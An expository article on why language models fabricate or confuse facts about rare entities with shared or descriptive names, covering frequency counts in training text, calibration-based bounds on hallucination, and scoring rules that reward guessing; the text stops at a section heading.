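# How language models answer questions about rare entities with generic names

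## Rare entities, generic names and the ways a model can answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people use them to look up facts, such as who someone was, when a company started or where a festival takes place. The answers are usually good when the subject is famous, but less dependable when it is a rare entity, meaning a particular person, organisation, place, work or event that the model's training text mentions only a few times. Many rare entities also have generic names, which add a second difficulty. A generic name does little to identify its subject, either because other people or things share it or because it consists of ordinary words.

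In an invented example, two people are named Ruth Palmer. One surveyed peat bogs in Ireland in the 1950s. She was born in Athlone in 1921 and appears in a few reports and a local obituary. The other was born in Leeds in 1958 and won Olympic medals as a swimmer, and a great deal has been written about her. A user asks a model when and where Ruth Palmer, the peat surveyor, was born.

| Kind of answer | What the model might write |
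|---|---|
| Correct | In 1921, in Athlone. |
| Fabricated | In 1917, in Cork. |
| About another bearer of the name | In 1958, in Leeds. |
| A blend of bearers | In 1921, in Leeds; she took up surveying after a career as a swimmer. |
| Vaguer but true | In Ireland, in the first half of the twentieth century. |
| Abstention | I have no reliable information about a peat surveyor of that name. |

Fabrication is specific false or baseless content stated as fact. Many researchers call it hallucination, and some call it confabulation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They also got three different wrong dates for his birthday.

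"Cork" and "Leeds" are equally wrong for the user, but they point to different faults. Cork isn't true of any Ruth Palmer, so the model made it up, while Leeds is true of a different Ruth Palmer. To tell the two faults apart, a grader has to compare the answer with what is on record about everyone with that name, which is much more work than marking it wrong. A right answer is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because the model may have guessed. A blind guess at a birthday is right one time in 365, as OpenAI points out, and "Ireland" is a decent guess for anyone who surveyed Irish bogs.

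Answers that blend two people are harder to spot. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) quote a model's biography of Dick Hanley that combines the birth year of a swimmer, 1936, with the death year of a man from American football, 1970. Each statement is true of some Dick Hanley, so a checker who takes the facts one by one finds nothing wrong, even though the biography describes a man who never existed. Another example gives John Hemming, the historian of the Incas, a physics degree that belongs to a different John Hemming. A reply that describes both people can be the best one available if it makes clear that they are different people.

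That is especially so when the user supplies only a name. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, sort replies to such questions into five kinds. They illustrate these with three judges named Day, who were born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. A complete answer matches all three judges to their states, and a partial answer does this for one or two of them. An ambiguous answer gives only "Alabama", a merged answer lists several states without saying whose they are, and the fifth kind is no answer. Lee and colleagues consider merging the most harmful, but they accept that an unexplained answer about the most likely person can be more useful than no answer. So "Leeds" would be a fair reply to a question that gave only the name "Ruth Palmer", but an error if the question also mentioned peat.

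A model can give a vaguer answer that is still true, an option that gets less attention than it deserves. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, illustrate it with Albert Einstein's date of birth. If a model's repeated answers disagree on the day and month but all fall in 1879, it should give the year. They also take from an existing dataset a question about who wrote *The Golden Gate*, which accepts "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" or "a novelist". Vikram Seth published a novel in verse under the same title, and only "a novelist" is true of both writers. A vaguer answer can therefore protect against picking the wrong entity with that name as well as against getting a detail wrong, but "a novelist" tells the reader little.

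Abstaining is even worse when the model could have answered. Ideally, a model would start abstaining exactly at its knowledge boundary, the line between facts it can reliably recall and facts it cannot. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), for example, the company's model Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

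### How a model comes to have facts

Most of a model's facts come from pretraining. Developers run an enormous quantity of text through the model, which computes at each point a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable next time. If "Dante was born in" comes before "Florence" in thousands of documents, thousands of small adjustments move the parameters in the same direction. The handful of pages on a peat surveyor change them very little. OpenAI notes that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and that the model trains only on examples of fluent writing.

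The model uses the same machinery to answer a question. It computes probabilities for the next token, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The model has no file on Ruth Palmer, and no step would raise an error if a record were missing. After the words "Ruth Palmer was born in", some place name will be the most probable, even if there is little evidence for it. Anthropic makes the same point about training, where the model must always guess the next word. Developers then have to work against this habit in later training, which also makes the raw text predictor behave like an assistant.

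A language model passes the text of a question through a stack of layers before it answers. At each layer, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The list depends on earlier words, so "Georgia" can produce a different list after a mention of Tbilisi than after a mention of Atlanta. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) use the list at the last token of a name to study which entity the name stands for inside the model.

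With retrieval, a search system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input along with the question before the model answers. The model can then use pages that hardly affected it in training. However, a search for a shared name may well return pages about several entities with that name, and the model that wrote the Dick Hanley biography had Wikipedia passages in its input.

### Two senses of "generic"

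A shared name belongs to several entities. Ordinary personal names are the obvious example, but abbreviations can be shared too. Lee and colleagues mention "ACL 2024", which could be a music festival in Austin or a conference on computational linguistics. Text about one entity can obscure text about others with the same name.

Sakata and colleagues call this mention ambiguity and distinguish it from mention variability, where one entity has several names. Their example of variability is a New Zealand rugby team known as both the Māori All Blacks and New Zealand Maori Rugby. The two are easy to confuse, and a dataset built to study one may deliberately exclude the other. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) ask about the same person under different names, such as Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento. To ensure each question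 had one right answer, they removed entities that share a main name, so their data cover aliases but not namesakes.

A descriptive name consists of ordinary words that suggest what the thing is. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) break such names into a more specific part and a recurring pattern, as in "Geneva" plus "International Music Competition". "Computational Methods in Systems Biology", a real conference, has a similar kind of name. A model with no memory of either event could still write a plausible first sentence about it, because the name gives the topic and the kind of event, and for the competition also the city. The name doesn't give the founding year or the organiser, which a user who has just read a fluent description will naturally ask for next.

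The words in a name can also be wrong. The cycling race Paris–Roubaix starts in Compiègne rather than Paris. So much text describes the race that a model has plenty of evidence to correct the name, but it may have almost none for a village festival that moved to the next valley and kept its old name. Descriptive names also make testing harder, because a model may answer correctly what something is or where it takes place by guessing from the name, without remembering anything about it.

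Some names are generic in both senses, because their words describe the thing and the description fits more than one thing. Lee and colleagues' questions include one about a "University Bridge" and one about a "New York Hotel".

### Measuring how rare an entity is

Here, an entity or fact is rare if its pretraining frequency is low, meaning that it seldom occurs in the text of the main training stage. Models recall facts better the more often that text repeats them, but nobody can measure this frequency perfectly.

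The simplest approach is to count a string of characters. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index that does this over about 46 terabytes of text. It uses an old technique that works like a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the characters that follow it. All the places where "Ruth Palmer" begins are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them from the length of that run without reading through the text. A short query takes under half a second.

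*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a curly quotation mark or a shifted line break makes a different string, so an exact count may understate how often a model met a passage but never overstates it. That holds for the sentences of 10 to 16 words that the paper counts, which are long enough to be specific to one book, but not for names. A count of "Ruth Palmer" misses "Dr Palmer" and "she" but includes every swimming result with that name, so it could be too low or too high for the surveyor. Another of the paper's warnings matters for obscure subjects: an index that is down also returns nothing, which looks just like a count of zero.

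Researchers can include aliases to catch more mentions, but some aliases could mean something else. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, count names and aliases over 7.4 trillion tokens after using another model to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. They filter only the aliases, so if an entity's main name is shared, the count would still include mentions of its namesakes.

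Descriptive names are overcounted in a different way, because a search can also match ordinary uses of the same words. Jung and Gonen add up the counts for four capitalizations of each name, including one all in lower case. They want to confirm that an invented name appears nowhere, so overcounting does no harm. The same total would be misleading as a measure of rarity, since "harvest festival" in lower case usually refers to a church service, not a registered event.

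A second approach tags the text by entity. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) run an entity linker, a program that attaches an identifier to each mention, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" are both tagged as Dante Alighieri. For the question of where Dante was born, they count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This comes closer to counting how often the fact is stated, although a page can mention both without connecting them, and the linker sometimes picks the wrong entity. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) combine a linker with Wikipedia's own hyperlinks and with software that identifies what a phrase like "the team" refers to. Their example is "Buffalo", which can mean a city, a football team or an animal, and a string search cannot distinguish between them.

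Tagging is less reliable for the rarest entities, because a count of zero may mean either that the text never mentions the entity or that the linker missed it. Kandpal and colleagues discard such cases, as do Nishida and colleagues in their frequency analysis, so the most obscure entities are the most likely to be excluded.

When developers keep their training text private, as many do, researchers use a popularity proxy, usually the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. Because each page covers only one bearer of a name, a famous namesake does not inflate its views much. But views measure how many people read about an entity, not how much text about it the model was trained on. Public interest can also shift after training ends. Mozafari and colleagues count views only through the end of 2024, when their models' training text ends, and name Greenland as a subject whose popularity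 changed later. An entity with no page, as would be the case for the surveyor, has no views.

### A common string and a rare person

Suppose that "Ruth Palmer" occurs 50,000 times in a model's training text, with 49,960 mentions referring to the swimmer and 40 to the surveyor. Counting the name alone would make the surveyor seem well documented, while a perfect entity count would give her 40 mentions. If the entity linker wrongly assigned just half a per cent of the swimmer's mentions to the surveyor, her count would rise by about 250 to roughly 290, seven times the true figure. If the linker instead favoured the more famous person, the surveyor's count might fall to zero. And if only two of her 40 mentions give her birthplace, those two matter most for a question about where she was born.

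How ambiguous is the name? Sakata and colleagues measure this by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of mentions that refer to bearer $i$. It is zero when the name always means the same entity and grows as the mentions spread out. With natural logarithms, a name split evenly between two bearers scores 0.69. "Ruth Palmer" scores 0.0065, which makes it almost unambiguous. That is a fair verdict for a reader who meets the name in a random sentence, and no comfort to the person asking about peat.

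If the 50,000 mentions were instead divided evenly among 1,250 women called Ruth Palmer, each would have 40. The entropy would rise to 7.1, while the total count for the name and the surveyor's own count would stay the same. The typical error would probably change from answering about the swimmer to inventing details or blending several women together, because no one woman would dominate the mentions.

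The wording of the question can offset these odds. If the word "peat" appears near 30 of the surveyor's 40 mentions and 10 of the swimmer's, the surveyor accounts for 30 of the 40 mentions near that word, or 75 per cent, compared with 0.08 per cent of all mentions of the name. Models don't store such counts, and training may not have linked the name to the word. Still, a model's score on questions about "Ruth Palmer" may not carry over to questions about "Ruth Palmer, the peat surveyor".

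## Why theory predicts guessing about facts seen once

The theory of fabrication starts from an easier case than Ruth Palmer's. Every question has one subject and one right answer, and the training text contains no errors. One might expect a model trained on nothing but true statements to produce only true statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model fresh from pretraining will not, if it is calibrated and the facts are of a certain kind. (Kalai is the researcher whose dissertation title the chatbot got wrong.)

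### Calibration and arbitrary facts

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gave a 30 per cent chance of rain. This standard is easy to meet, since a forecaster who gives the annual average every day is also calibrated. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it produces with any given probability have, on average, the same probability in the kind of text it learned from. They define calibration over statements rather than words because a fact can be worded in many ways. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, write mostly gibberish even though they are calibrated word by word.

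Pretraining tends to produce calibration as a side effect. OpenAI gives an argument for a weak form of calibration. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training keeps making such changes until none of them helps.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from rules or other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the example of *The Shining*'s publication year, 1977, which a model can learn only by seeing it in text. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523, by contrast, is systematic, so a model can learn the rule behind it.

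A descriptive name can make a fact less arbitrary. The name of the Geneva International Music Competition includes its city, so the theory applies to its founding year but not to its location. The theory also applies more to the peat surveyor's town of birth than to her country of birth.

### Using facts seen once to estimate facts never seen

Nobody can directly count the facts that the training text leaves out, but Alan Turing devised an estimate, published by I. J. Good in 1953, that requires only the text itself. It is the share of statements in the text whose fact occurs exactly once. If we remove a statement at random, its fact will be missing from the remaining text only if that fact occurred exactly once. The share of such statements is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen statement contains a fact found nowhere else in the text, which is a good guess at the chance that the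 next statement will contain a new fact.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays. Of these, 80 million concern a million well-known people, with 80 statements each. The other 20 million concern 20 million people, with one statement each. These one-off statements make up 20 per cent of the total, so about 20 per cent of any further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. The estimate divides by the number of statements. Dividing by the number of people is an easy mistake, and would give 20 million out of 21 million, or 95 per cent.

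This estimate implies that a calibrated model will fabricate birthdays. Birthdays missing from the training text make up about 20 per cent of birthday statements in the world, so about the same share of the model's own birthday statements will be about birthdays missing from that text. Nothing in the training text shows which of these statements are right. Each missing person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20 per cent is false.

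The theorem uses the facts seen once only to estimate how much was never seen. It doesn't show that a model will get the once-seen birthdays wrong. To show that nobody can prove a much higher minimum error rate, Kalai and Vempala describe a learner that memorises every fact in the text, including those that appear once, and guesses only about the rest. OpenAI summarises the result by saying that a base model (one with pretraining only) should fabricate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts if 20 per cent appear once, which is easy to misread as a claim that the model will fabricate on those same facts. Real models may well forget a fact they have seen once, but that would be an additional source of error.

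### The bound and its assumptions

In its simplest form, Kalai and Vempala's result holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent over possible training texts:

$$\text{fabrication rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of one-offs and $n$ is the number of documents. The fraction with 300 in it compares the number of true statements of some kind with the number of plausible false ones. For lunches it is practically zero, because people could have eaten so many things in so many places. If half of the posts about lunches occur once, a calibrated model should therefore fabricate about half of the lunches it reports. For birthdays the fraction is 300/364, or 0.82, which is far more than the 0.20 it is subtracted from. The bound is then negative, so even a model that never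 fabricates birthdays would satisfy it.

OpenAI's 2025 paper, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues, has a version that does work for birthdays:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The singleton rate, sr, is again the share of one-offs, $|E|$ is the number of wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With 100 million statements, 20 per cent one-offs and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 per cent. With only a million statements, it falls to about 8 per cent because the estimate is less certain. The paper also constructs a calibrated learner with an error rate barely above 20 per cent, so the bound is close to the best possible.

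The original result assumes that documents are drawn independently from a world that doesn't change, that each contains at most one fact, that every stated fact is true, and that falsehoods far outnumber facts. It also assumes the model writes without a question to answer, although the 2025 version adds questions. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice. Errors in the training text, for instance, would presumably add to the errors in the output. Kalai and Vempala concede, though, that real text might help the model in ways their setting leaves out, such as by putting several facts in one document.

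The theorem depends most on regularity, the assumption that once the training text is fixed, no unseen statement is more likely than any other to be true, and none is likely to come up more often. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without the second condition, the error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound no longer rules anything out, and one could hope to escape fabrication by collecting more text. The paper also separates the theorem's claim that a calibrated model must fabricate at all from its claim that the rate of fabrication roughly equals the share of missing facts.

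Kalai and Vempala think some facts would still appear only once in training text that covers most of the web. Developers remove duplicates, and in many natural collections a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Obituaries and the minutes of public meetings contain many such facts, and are where a peat surveyor would be mentioned.

### Judging a statement and producing one

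The 2025 paper reaches its bound by comparing two tasks. One is to produce a true statement, and the other is to judge whether a given statement is true. The judging test, called Is-It-Valid, consists half of true statements from the training distribution and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge: it accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is now the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Then

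$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements.

The proof considers the judge's two possible mistakes separately. The first is accepting a false statement. Such a statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above $1/|E|$, since otherwise the judge would have rejected it. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's false output as to the judge's errors.

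Now suppose the judge rejects true statements. These statements make up some share of real text, and a calibrated model produces low-probability statements about as often as they appear in real text. Little of that output can be true, because there are few true statements among them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the rest is false.

For the birthday of a person absent from the training text, the formula's minimum error is very close to the model's actual error. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is therefore wrong about all the true statements, which make up half the test. The formula doubles this error rate of one half and subtracts 1/364, giving a minimum error of 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

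Adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text would help less than one might hope. OpenAI's theorem covers this case, and the calibrated learner in its proof abstains on a question as often as the text does, whether or not it has seen the answer. Obituaries are also unlikely to say "I don't know" about a date, because the people who write them know it.

A judge can also fail on facts that the training text repeats, if the model is poorly suited to the job. Authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and servers, so few references should appear only once, yet models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible reason, since a model has to store so much else in its parameters. Similarly, the birthplace of the surveyor in the earlier example appears in two of her 40 mentions, so the theory gives no reason why an ideal learner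 should get it wrong. If a real model does, the explanation has to come from how models learn from a few mentions.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain when it can only guess. OpenAI argues that this has not fully worked because most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. OpenAI examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an abstention below a helpful answer with factual errors.

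This kind of grading also gives 0 to the best reply to a question about a shared name, such as "Which Ruth Palmer do you mean?" Answering with the swimmer's birthplace scores 1 if the grader had the swimmer in mind.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model so. For a confidence threshold $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect

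$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, which doesn't fit its own formula.) An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points, so answering pays. At 70 per cent it is worth 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, and the model should abstain. A blind guess at a birthday now loses almost 3 points.

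Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this work published in *Nature*. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. Judging from the scores, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28 to 9 per cent of questions, but it also cut right answers from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero, where the procedure picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

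Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

The arithmetic showing that guessing raises a model's expected score is hard to dispute. How much this contributes to fabrication in deployed models is less certain, because a survey of benchmarks shows how researchers grade models, but not how strongly the grades shape them. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise for these scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure it. They also note that stating the rule has a drawback, since real users rarely say how serious a mistake would be.

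### When several people share the name

The theory does not cover questions whose subject is unclear. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The error depends on what the user meant, but the theory's definitions include only the question and the answer. Shared names would also distort the count of facts seen once. If the text gave one birthday for each of 1,250 women called Ruth Palmer, the question "When was Ruth Palmer born?" would occur 1,250 times and would not count as a one-off, even though each woman's birthday occurs only once.

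Elementary probability can extend the reasoning to such names. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers and not a published result. If a name has several bearers, then

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{name}) = \sum_{\text{bearers}} P(\text{bearer} \mid \text{name}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{bearer})$$

Suppose three people share a name and have 900, 90 and 10 mentions in the training text, and the model weights them by their mentions. The person with the fewest mentions gets 1 per cent of the weight. Even if the model had stored her birthplace perfectly, it would give that answer only 1 per cent of the time when a question identified her by name alone, unless one of the others came from the same town.

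Suppose the user now adds a clue, such as a profession, that fits the rarest bearer 100 times better than it fits the other two. Her 10 mentions then count as 1,000, so her share becomes 1,000 out of 1,990, or about 50 per cent.

That still may not produce the right answer, because the model often hasn't learned a rare person's birthplace. For example, it might put all its probability on one birthplace for each of the two better-known people, but spread its probability for the rarest person over many towns, with 10 per cent on the most likely one.

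| Clue fits the rarest bearer | Weight of the rarest bearer | Probability of her likeliest town | Probability of the best-known bearer's birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than the others | 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100 times better | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 10,000 times better | 99% | 10% | 0.9% |

With the clue that fits 100 times better, the rarest bearer is the most probable person, but the most probable town is still her famous namesake's birthplace. The namesake's 45 per cent all goes to one town, while the rarest bearer's 50 per cent is spread across many. With a much stronger clue, the namesake becomes improbable, and the model will probably invent a birthplace instead. Rarity and the shared name cause separate errors, so a better description of the person can fix a mix-up between people but can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

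Real models need not follow this sum, and whether added context helps in practice is a question for experiments.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai and Vempala accept this, and the 2025 paper states that fabrication is inevitable only for base models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate. By the theorem, it would also be badly calibrated as a model of text, as anything that makes no errors must be. Training can move a model partway toward declining when it doesn't know. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining cut wrong answers substantially without severe damage to performance, particularly in larger models.

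Kalai and Vempala also give another counterexample. Any language model can be altered so that 99 per cent of its outputs are just the word "yay". It then fabricates in fewer than 1 per cent of its outputs, and its predictions of real documents get worse by less than 7 bits per document, which is tiny for all but very short documents. So good prediction, by the measure that pretraining uses, doesn't strictly force a model to fabricate, and the bound also requires the model to be calibrated.

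Losing calibration in later training would therefore be a problem, and there is evidence that this happens. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred answers, and clearly worse calibrated afterwards. Choosing among four letters is a narrower test than the calibration of free statements in the theorem. Kalai and colleagues reply that the decline is to be expected, since a model that has learned not to fabricate ought to be poorly calibrated in their sense. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) deliberately introduces miscalibration to concentrate probability on well-learned facts, and finds less fabrication.

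The reply is sound, but it means the bound no longer sets a minimum error rate once later training has moved a model away from calibration. That move can increase errors as well as reduce them. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human feedback rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, which would leave a model both uncalibrated and prone to fabricate. The theorem therefore explains where a finished chatbot's tendency to guess comes from, but not how much of it remains.

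Another limit, which matters more to anyone asking about one particular person, is that the bound is an average over statements or questions in the proportions of the training text. In the birthday example, an ideal learner has a 20 per cent error rate because it gets almost every birthday wrong when the text leaves it out, while making almost no errors about the million well-known people. Users don't ask in those proportions. Someone tracing a family tree might ask only about people whose birthdays the text leaves out, and the average would be a poor guide to the answers they get.

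## What counts in training text predict about recall

The theory's ideal learner remembers a fact after reading it once. Real models usually need many more readings, and Kandpal and colleagues were among the first to measure how many. They ran their entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of training text and two standard sets of factual questions. For each question, a program picked one entity from the accepted answers, then picked the entity in the question that shares the most documents with it. Every document that mentions both entities, such as Dante and Florence, counts as relevant to the question.

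The researchers hand-labelled a sample of 300 documents that had been counted as relevant. They found that 33 per cent contained enough to answer the question, 27 per cent contained part of what was needed, and 40 per cent were no help. A count of 1,000 therefore represents about 330 documents that state the fact, and a count of 3 may represent one or none.

Accuracy still rose with the count. BLOOM, an openly released model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25 per cent of trivia questions right when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000. The other models in the study followed the same pattern. Model size also mattered. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that nanochat, another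 model with public training text, was more than twice as accurate when the answer was frequent in that text as when it was rare.

### Checking for a cause

A correlation like this could also arise because questions about obscure subjects are harder for anyone. Kandpal and colleagues looked at human performance on one of the question sets. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so bad wording can't explain the models' errors. However, those people had the background text in front of them, so the comparison tests the questions rather than anyone's memory.

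Removing text from the training data is a stronger check. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus. They then chose 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents themselves improve recall.

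The experiment is less precise than it sounds, because the deletions removed about 30 per cent of the corpus and shortened training by the same share. It also gives almost no information about rare facts, because neither model could answer questions about them well, so there was little accuracy to lose.

### Which count predicts best

Kandpal and colleagues also tried counting only the documents that mention the entity in the question, or only those that mention the answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose entity and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. These counts seem to predict accuracy only because common entities tend to appear alongside many others.

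Gottesman and colleagues found the same with LMEnt, a set of 12 small models they trained only on Wikipedia, with entity mentions tagged throughout. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than the mention count or page views of either one.

Counts in training text also correlate with how models represent facts internally. For some relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, one linear formula turns the hidden state for "Miles Davis" into the one for "trumpet", and the same formula works for other musicians. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that across 25 relations, the quality of such formulas had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appear together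 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none at all). The correlation was 0.66 for subjects alone and 0.59 for answers alone. Each data point is an average over a whole relation, so the result doesn't show how many mentions one obscure musician needs.

Popularity proxies can be less accurate than these figures suggest. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) compared how often millions of entities appear in Wikidata, a public database of facts, with how often their names appear in an 11-terabyte training corpus. The correlation was only 0.29, perhaps partly because the corpus count matches strings and so includes other entities with the same name.

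Gottesman and colleagues measured how often a string search returns passages that are not about the entity. When they searched for an entity's main name exactly as written and went deep into the results, about 84 per cent of the passages were about the entity. Adding aliases and ignoring capital letters lowered this to 27 per cent, while the share for passages found with their entity tags stayed above 97 per cent.

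A rare person with a common name gets a high count when mentions of namesakes are included, but models still recall facts about that person poorly. If a dataset contains enough of these people, frequency will look less important for recall than it is. Nishida and colleagues removed entities that shared a main name and found that an entity's frequency predicted accuracy better than the frequency of the particular name used in the question.

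### Averages and single facts

The research institute Ai2 publishes the training text of its OLMo language models, along with copies of the models saved partway through training. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that contain both its subject and its object. In the last copy they tested, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the chance of a correct answer. The correlation was weak at the start of training but already strong after about 125 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the way through.

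The correlation of 0.93 is between the count and the chance of a correct answer, averaged over many facts. The count predicts individual facts much less reliably. Liu and colleagues predicted that the model would recall a fact if its count was above a cut-off, using whichever cut-off worked best in each language. These predictions were right for 60 per cent of facts in Spanish and 84 per cent in Greek, with the other languages in between.

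In English, the best cut-off for predicting whether the model would answer correctly was 108 documents, and those predictions were right for 82 per cent of facts. The model answered about 80 per cent of the English questions correctly, so predicting a correct answer every time, without using the counts, would have been almost as accurate.

In some of the cases where counts failed to predict recall, the model got a rare fact right. A fact may be rare in Catalan text but common in English text, and Liu and colleagues found that the model could sometimes use what it learned from English to answer in Catalan, mostly for relations that involve names. They suspect that shared vocabulary helps, since the languages where this happened most use the Latin alphabet. If so, a name spelled the same way in two languages would help, as long as it refers to the same person in both.

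The LMEnt models learned facts unevenly, losing some as they gained others. Gottesman and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and recorded which facts it had gained or lost since the previous test. It gained 8 per cent of the facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times in the training text, and lost 5.2 per cent of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Overall, it both gained and lost frequent facts more often than rare ones. It lost more frequent facts partly because a model can only lose facts it has already learned, and some of the losses may be answers that alternate between right and wrong.

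Still, frequency alone doesn't decide what a model learns or forgets. The model did best on facts about countries and facts about religion at different stages of training. Wording may also matter. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had more often appeared in passages that name both entities outright, rather than using a pronoun like "he" or a description like "the 47th president". Wording can't explain which of the rarest facts the model learned, because their passages named both entities outright whether or not the model learned the fact.

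### A famous name first

In a study by He and colleagues, an OLMo model with 13 billion parameters accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego, although each statement implies the other. The researchers then tested thousands of such pairs of statements on a larger OLMo model, using relations that work the same in both directions, such as marriage. In each pair, one entity had names that appear more than 100,000 times in the training text, and the other had names that appear fewer than 1,000 times.

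| Question about a married couple | Share the model accepted |
|---|---|
| Is [famous person] married to [rare person]? | 71% |
| Is [rare person] married to [famous person]? | 45% |

When both spouses were famous, the order made no significant difference. For countries and regions that share a border, the effect was small or absent. He and colleagues suggest that text usually mentions the famous person first and the obscure one second, so the model is trained mostly on that order. That is plausible, but every statement in the test was true, so a model that is more likely to answer "yes" when a question opens with a famous name would produce the same pattern, even if it recalled the marriage no better in that order.

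The test also leaves out most people with generic names. He and colleagues counted name strings, so a little-known man called John Smith would be grouped with the frequent entities, and the rare group consists of people whose names are also rare.

### A formula for model size and topic

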